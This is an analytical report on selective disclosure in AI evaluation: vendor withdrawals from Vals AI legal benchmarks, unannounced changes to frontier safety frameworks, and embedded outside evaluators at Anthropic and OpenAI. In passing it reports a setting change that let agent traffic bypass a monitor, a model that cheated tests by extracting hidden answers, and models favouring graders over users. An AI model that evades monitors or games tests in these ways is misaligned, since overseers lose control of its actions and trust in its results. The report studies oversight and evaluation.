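Vals AI, an American company that tests language models, publishes scores for named products. Its two 2025 reports on legal AI also reveal some of the selection behind those scores. The February report, in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, covers seven tasks chosen by law firms, such as summarising documents, marking up contracts ("redlining") and searching EDGAR, the American database of company filings. Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw from any task or the whole study before publication. For comparison, freelance lawyers answered the same questions without knowing they were part of a study.

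| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | Oliver (Vecflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Questions about documents | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarising | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Redlining | 79.7% | Not entered | 53.6% | 65.0% | Not entered |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7% | Not entered | 64.8% | 77.8% | Not entered |
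| Chronologies | 80.2% | 78.0% | Withdrew | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| EDGAR research | 70.1% | Not entered | Not entered | Withdrew | 55.2% |

A fifth vendor, LexisNexis, withdrew from the data extraction, summarising and document question-answering tasks after Vals had written the report. Vendors had therefore signed up for 25 combinations of product and task and withdrew from five, a count that readers cannot make from a system card.

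The choice of tasks can change which product appears best. CoCounsel had the highest average in the study, 79.5%, but entered only four tasks. Harvey averaged 80.6% on those four tasks. Its average over all six tasks it entered was 77.5%, because it scored 65.0% on redlining and 77.8% on transcript analysis. Vals warned readers that the overall averages were not comparable. Vendors could have an innocent reason for skipping a task, since they signed up only for work their products were meant to do.

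Companies made a further selection when they advertised their results. vLex titled its announcement *Vincent AI Meets or Exceeds Human Benchmarks in Legal GenAI Benchmarking Study*. Vincent beat the lawyers on three tasks and came close on data extraction, but it trailed them by 26 points on redlining. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* cites the study as showing that CoCounsel outperformed other vendors in core tasks such as summarising. That was true of summarising, but Harvey scored higher on the other three tasks both entered.

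Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and OpenAI's ChatGPT on about 200 legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and practising lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, which was also the average for the legal products.

LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) points out that the three largest AI legal research platforms were all missing from the benchmark. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for "enterprise AI tools".

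The companies that stayed in the test benefited from the absence of others. Alexi (2025) noted in its announcement that "many well-known legal technology companies chose not to participate". Thomson Reuters later promoted a benchmark it had built itself, to which it says more than 100 legal experts contributed (Thomson Reuters, 2026). A vendor may well know best what its customers need from a test, but it also decides what the test measures and which results to publish.

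### What does a withdrawal show?

Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would, "rightly or wrongly", read LexisNexis's withdrawal in February as a damning indictment of its results. LexisNexis said in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) that it withdrew because it had released a major upgrade that made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate".

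The explanation is plausible, because products change quickly and a customer reading the old score might have underestimated the new version. LexisNexis also stayed in the legal research part of the study, which Vals had not yet published. But the upgrade does not explain LexisNexis's absence from the October results, since Vals collected fresh answers for those in July, months after the upgrade.

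vLex's objection has some merit too. Vals sent each product a single question with no follow-up and did not use features that guide a lawyer through a longer piece of work. It acknowledges that lawyers do not necessarily do research this way. However, vLex had taken part in February and agreed to the October study before deciding that it was unsuitable. It may have learned more about the design in the meantime, but a company with an excellent score would have had less reason to leave over the design.

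Readers should therefore treat a withdrawal as evidence of a weak result, but not proof. Suppose that a vendor is equally likely to have a strong or a weak score, and that vendors withdraw 40% of weak scores and 10% of strong ones. Then 80% of withdrawn scores are weak. If upgrades and badly designed tests are common enough that vendors withdraw 30% of strong scores instead of 10%, only 57% of withdrawn scores are weak. A withdrawal after testing is usually more suspicious than never entering, because readers know that the vendor had a result to withhold.

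A withdrawal is also weak evidence about a product as a whole. Harvey withdrew from EDGAR research but still had the highest score on five of the other six tasks. A general upgrade would not easily explain the withdrawal, because Harvey kept its other scores. The test itself might explain it, since Vals admits that the EDGAR questions did not suit the way these products work.

Thomson Reuters had good results in February but stayed out in October, so its absence is weaker evidence of a poor product. A market leader may have little to gain from a comparison with small rivals and a cheaper general chatbot, especially if the chatbot might do nearly as well.

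Vals might not have been able to publish much without giving vendors the right to withdraw, because they could have refused to join if it had insisted on publishing every score. Rayan Krishnan of Vals told Artificial Lawyer that getting everyone involved had been like a major "diplomatic mission". The February report named the vendors that withdrew, so readers know where its results are missing. The October report mentions only that vendors who had signed up earlier "chose not to be included", and LawSites reported vLex's withdrawal.

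### From one case to a general claim

A case study is good evidence that something has happened or can be done. The insurer's study shows that a chatbot can hallucinate even when it draws on a single document about road safety. The hospital's study shows that an application can reach the right recommendation from a wrong fact. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on its instructions and the subject. That is a reason not to rely on a model's system card when judging an application built on that model. If the testers reported accurately, these findings hold even though the companies volunteered.

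In the five pilot studies that report hours, deployers and testers recorded between about 30 and 150 hours of work per application. A company planning a test can conclude that a useful one may be possible within that range. The middle of the range is not a reliable estimate of the usual time, because the figures come from projects that reached publication, and some leave out part of the staff time.

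A claim that a method works needs more care. If ten testers tried a method, it worked for one, and only that tester published, the study would correctly show that the method can work. But a deployer deciding whether to use it would also want to know that it failed for the other nine.

Claims about how often something happens are much harder to support. Suppose that 200 companies run similar chatbots. Half of the chatbots give wrong answers 2% of the time and half 20% of the time, so the average is 11%. If 15 companies with good chatbots and 5 with bad ones volunteer for testing, the average among the volunteers is 6.5%. If worried companies are more eager to get help, and the volunteers are instead 5 companies with good chatbots and 15 with bad ones, the average is 15.5%. Even if every volunteer published its exact failure rate, readers would not know whether the volunteers' average was above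 or below the industry's.

The October legal study has the same limit, although it reports its scores in full. It shows that some AI products can match or beat practising lawyers on this set of research questions, but not that the typical legal AI product can. Vals's February report mentions more than 80 AI legal assistants on the market, and only four products took part in October, one of them a general chatbot.

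Case studies can also make a practice look more common than it is. In 12 of the pilot's 17 applications (about 70%), a person checked the output as part of the normal process, but the share among all deployers may be different. All 17 applications had an outside tester because the pilot required one, so the pilot can't be used to estimate how common outside testing is.

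## Are changes to published safety commitments announced?

A company can change the promises about future tests in its safety framework when it releases a new version, and it can choose which changes to mention. A reader who relies on the company's summary of the new version may never learn that a promise was removed.

### From the Seoul summit to twelve frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Most other frameworks came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed voluntary commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them, according to the law firm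 Freshfields. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

Twelve companies published frameworks. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised but weak evidence of what it does, because the company may take precautions it never wrote down or break promises it published. Stelling and colleagues point to the late model card for Grok 4 as a broken promise, since xAI had committed to sharing test results. xAI's draft framework had also set capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published that August, left out the thresholds.

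Companies sometimes report gaps between their safety commitments and their practice. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported problems that nobody could have learned about from the policy itself. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached 54%. The benchmark is demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is.

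Scores for transparency about test results varied much more, from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it had promised to publish summaries and to report to its board and, in some cases, the government. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Anthropic's score of 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Any such score goes out of date when a company revises its framework, so readers need to know what changed.

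### Counting the changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers could learn about these changes from the companies. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with any accounts the companies had published of what they changed. These accounts were lists of changes, announcements or "redlines" (copies of the document that mark every insertion and deletion). Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared the old and new texts for 12 revisions. Eight came with an account, and the other four were all by xAI, which published none.

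Zhu tracked individual commitments, meaning any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether with "must", "will" or "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or as a recommendation. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

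A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose, or to whom
- what happens as a result

Rewording a commitment without changing its strength does not count as a change. Dropping an item from a list does count if the list begins with "including", because that list defines what the commitment covers, but usually not if it begins with "for example".

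Zhu then asked, for each change, whether someone who read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed in that direction. Meta used to commit to not releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now says it may deploy one with sufficient safeguards. Meta states this in its change log, so Zhu counted the change as announced. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It wrote in its change log about "adjusting the update cadence" but didn't say that the discussions would be less frequent, so Zhu counted the change as partly announced. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its change log covers this, so Zhu classed the change as silent.

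The study has two measures, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it revised its published safety commitments from version 2.2 to 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate).

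| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
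| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Across the eight revisions, readers could not fully identify 64% of material changes from the companies' accounts (the strict rate) and had no indication of 30% (the lenient rate). Both rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text, because when a company summarises a whole section in one line, splitting that section into more commitments produces more unannounced changes. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

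The same figures show that it is risky to assume a company has kept a commitment it does not mention. The earlier versions of these eight frameworks contained 361 commitments. The companies kept about 120 without material change and altered or removed another 77 without mentioning it. So they had altered or removed about 39% of the roughly 200 commitments that their accounts did not mention.

Both headline rates exclude xAI because it published no account of its changes to check. Its four revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rates also exclude the revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, and including those would lower both rates.

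Companies can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file but kept the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But in early 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope of version 1.1, so the framework no longer covered models that matched the most advanced capabilities without exceeding them.

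### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's version 3.0 had more material changes than any other revision in the study. It kept nine of the 69 earlier commitments without material change, strengthened four, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 56. It also added 26 new commitments.

The largest change concerned pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delaying a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

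Other future commitments also became weaker. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it will make a full argument that it has reduced the risks. It did not lower the safeguards it already had.

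Anthropic (2026) explained the main change at length in its announcement and gave three reasons for it. First, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Third, the safeguards required at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

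Williams and Freund report a further justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A strict promise can therefore make the published evidence less reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, similarly writes in his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressure".

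Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, but concluded that it was better to admit the constraints than to retain a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Anthropic's additions included regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals.

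Anthropic's account left out many smaller changes. The new policy drops a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also planned security audits, which it expected to include independent validation and tests by well-known experts. Zhu found a less specific version of this plan in a separate compliance document, but Anthropic's account did not connect that document to the change. Anthropic announced that it would publish a risk report every three to six months, but not that it had dropped its rule of reassessing a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Williams and Freund add that radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the policy without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic now thinks them unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

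Version 3.0 includes a promise to record the differences from the previous version in its change log. The entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

The 67% figure makes this revision sound more secretive than it was. The study counts each change equally, so the end of the pause commitment, which Anthropic discussed openly, has the same weight as the removal of a detail about audits. Anyone who read the announcement would have understood the main point. The count is more useful to an auditor or regulator who needs to know whether a particular promise is still in force.

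### Are weakened promises mentioned less often?

Across all 12 revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%). That figure counts removed commitments but not new ones. With the 173 additions included, 48% of all material changes made a framework weaker. The 75% also includes changes that weakened a commitment in one respect and strengthened it in another, which Zhu counted as weakenings. Without them, the share is 70%.

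Companies were about as likely to hint at a weakening as at a strengthening, but less likely to make the weakening clear. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. One level had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024, but the new version refers only to "historical rates".

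The gap between 70% and 52% also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, whose two revisions contained 23 weakenings and 17 strengthenings. The company fully announced none of the weakenings but announced 11 of the strengthenings. Without those two revisions, the rates are 65% and 59%. Anthropic's rewrite contributes almost nothing to the gap because it had only four strengthenings, and the company failed to identify three of them.

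Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is "structural secrecy", an idea Diane Vaughan used to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, specialised staff each see only their own part of the work, and nobody sees how the departures from the rules add up. With a safety framework, the people who write the change log would describe the changes they intended, theme by theme, and overlook the individual promises that changed as a result. This would explain why companies announced a third of all changes only in general terms, but not why they were vaguer about changes that weakened their commitments.

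The other explanation is "decoupling", in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Such an organisation would readily describe its new safeguards and say less about those it had relaxed. Zhu thinks this better fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings, but draws no conclusion about intent, since change-log writers may just be enthusiastic about what they have added. If most of that difference comes from Google DeepMind, there is little evidence of decoupling across the industry. Structural secrecy could explain much of the rest.

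### How far to trust the figures

Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person coded the changes independently. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did most of the initial coding and the later checks, and 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own policy. Nothing in the results suggests that this favoured the company.

The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's decisions on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

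The lenient rate was sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore safer to conclude that most changes were not clearly announced than to say how many went entirely unmentioned.

Eight revisions are also too few to compare types of account. The strict rate was 61% for companies that listed their changes and 70% for those that described them in prose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Length did not seem to help much. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest strict rate in the study. The study doesn't include another industry for comparison, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. Companies that revise their privacy policies or environmental targets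 might do no better, since many companies stopped mentioning their 2020 emissions targets without saying whether they had met them.

### Listing or marking every change

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. This is very weak evidence of the law's effect, because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. A company can also justify a revision in full without listing what it changed, so companies could comply fully with the law without changing the rate.

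Zhu proposes that developers should have to either list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, or publish a redline. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines. It has issued them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1, which Anthropic had described as a minor update. The redline marked all five material changes, but the company's written summaries did not identify two of them.

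A redline doesn't distinguish a corrected comma from a deleted promise, and it would have been of little use for version 3.0, where almost all the text was new. A list of changes is easier to read, but the company decides which changes are material enough to include, so a reader would still need the old text to check it.

Earlier versions of safety commitments are not always available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a change log covering four versions since December 2025, but the first three were no longer on the company's site when Zhu looked for them. Readers could see what Anthropic said it had changed but could not check whether the list was complete.

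## Do outside evaluators and disclosure laws remove the selection?

Developers decide what goes into their own change logs and system cards. Outside evaluators and disclosure laws take away some of that control. In 2026, some evaluators won the right to publish findings that a developer dislikes, and California began to require safety reports that had been voluntary. But developers still choose most of what evaluators examine, and none of the laws discussed below requires them to list every test they ran.

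### What the developer still decides

Outside evaluators often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

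In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor, a flaw that nobody could have found by testing the finished model from outside.

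The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In both cases the developer controlled what the evaluators could see. A developer can also choose its evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A developer may also screen the individuals an evaluator sends. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends to work in OpenAI's offices.

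Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer that can choose when to commission a review may do so when it expects a good result. Suppose that a developer's monitoring system has a serious hole in half of all quarters, and that the developer guesses correctly 80% of the time whether there is one. If it invites evaluators only when it expects them to find nothing, they will find a hole in 20% of their reviews rather than half, even if they are honest and never miss one. A fixed schedule would remove this distortion but give the developer time to prepare. Food and nuclear inspectors avoid that problem by arriving unannounced.

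### Who controls what the evaluator publishes?

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure by an evaluator: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. A developer may also have an "exit clause", which lets it block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it also lets the developer suppress the findings that readers most need.

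Suppose that evaluators carry out 20 assessments and find a serious problem in eight. If developers block half of the bad reports and none of the good ones, readers see 16 reports, and a quarter of them describe a serious problem, compared with 40% of all the assessments. Readers can tell that four reports are missing only if they know that 20 assessments took place.

METR worked under several sets of terms in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None could veto the report, but each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly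 relevant to its conclusions.

In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

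Anthropic had even more power over the METR team's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Still, readers would probably never have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked.

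### METR at Anthropic

The terms changed in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the developer could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

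These limits restrict why a company can redact material but not how much it can redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

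Commercial sensitivity is a plausible reason for the redactions, since all of a company's rivals would be interested in a study of what makes its research faster. But it applies to nearly all the useful evidence on the subject. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed with METR.

The main conclusions survived. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment, did about fifteen interviews with staff and worked at the company for eleven weeks.

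METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's wording in the public and private versions of its August risk report, both of which METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"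 would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate about its central estimate, so readers who saw only that version had no reason to question it. Only an outsider who saw both versions could notice that the public one left out the less reassuring part of an uncertain judgement.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

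Apollo and Transluce have published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

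The rule about employees is a significant filter. If an engineer mentioned that a team had dropped a troublesome test, and no document proved it, OpenAI would decide whether the public heard about it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises to report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

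Many researchers were disappointed, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. By early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The narrower access could leave Apollo unable to reach a finding.

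### What silence means under each set of terms

| Assessment | Could the developer stop publication? | What could it remove? | What can readers learn about the gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, early 2026 | Not the report, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | Only redactions METR judged highly relevant |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, for conclusions based on non-public information | Confidential details | The terms of the review |
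| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | Yes | Any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, November | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The published terms mention no veto | Confidential information, and staff remarks OpenAI won't confirm | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |
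| Transluce at OpenAI | Only for results on internal models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions mattered |

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic leaves the least room for findings to be withheld without explanation. Anthropic could not veto publication, so if METR announced an assessment and never published it, METR would have to explain why. METR is also allowed to disclose that Anthropic redacted something important, so it is somewhat reassuring when METR reports no such redaction. Readers can infer nothing about subjects that METR did not examine.

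The absence of bad news from OpenAI will be harder to interpret. Readers could learn nothing about internal models from a Transluce report with no findings about them, because the agreement forbids such findings. If a report is late, OpenAI may have asked for a delay or the evaluators may need more time. If a report reaches no conclusion, the question may have been difficult or the evaluators may have lacked access, a problem Apollo has complained about. The right to describe these limits is therefore valuable, because it lets readers tell whether the evaluators found nothing or were unable to look.

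### When honest testers still give a biased picture

Even without restricting what evaluators may see and say, a developer might influence the evidence by choosing whom to work with. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described this process in a 2017 paper, *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

One of their examples is research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies supported researchers who judged these drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats, which was easy to measure and made the drugs look good. A large trial later found that some of the drugs made patients more likely to die. Many of the researchers had sincerely believed in their method before any company paid them, so they did not need to lie.

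In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists use different methods to compare treatments, and some methods happen to favour a company's product. The company can't change anyone's results, but it can fund the scientists whose methods suit it. Those scientists run more experiments and publish more, and newcomers copy the methods of the most productive scientists. The whole field can drift towards the wrong answer even though every scientist in it is honest.

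A simple calculation shows how this could happen in AI testing. Suppose half of all AI systems have a serious flaw. Half of the testing is done by strict firms, which find 80% of the flaws, and half by lenient firms, which find 40%. Neither group raises false alarms, so strict firms clear 60% of the systems they test and lenient firms clear 80%. If each group's share of next year's work equals its share of the systems cleared this year, the strict firms' share drops from 50% to 43% after one year and 19% after five. Over those five years, the proportion of flaws that testers find falls from 60% to 48%, although no firm has changed its method or hidden a result.

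### Does this apply to AI testers?

The process needs testers with different methods and customers who can choose between them. AI testing has both, as the case studies from Singapore's Sandbox illustrate.

An evaluator's choice of method can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. But three honest evaluators could each have used a different one of these rules and published only that result, and a developer that wanted its model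 to look less capable would have preferred the evaluator that counted cheating as failure.

Refusing payment does not fully solve the problem, because an evaluator also needs access. METR, which is unusually open about this, says its work relies on good relationships with companies. While preparing the Frontier Risk Report, it contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These are modest concessions, and METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that refused to make them might have lost access and published less.

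Some evidence suggests that the largest developers are not choosing lenient evaluators. METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring and later worked inside the company. OpenAI invited Apollo back after their earlier research together had shown that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what users had asked for. These companies are also under heavy scrutiny, so a report from an obviously friendly evaluator would have little credibility.

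When a small company wants a certificate for its chatbot, however, its customers may not be able to tell testing firms apart, and few journalists will investigate. Holman and Bruner's model seems more worrying in such cases, although nobody appears to have measured whether lenient AI testers win more business.

### Accreditation, pooled money and assigned testers

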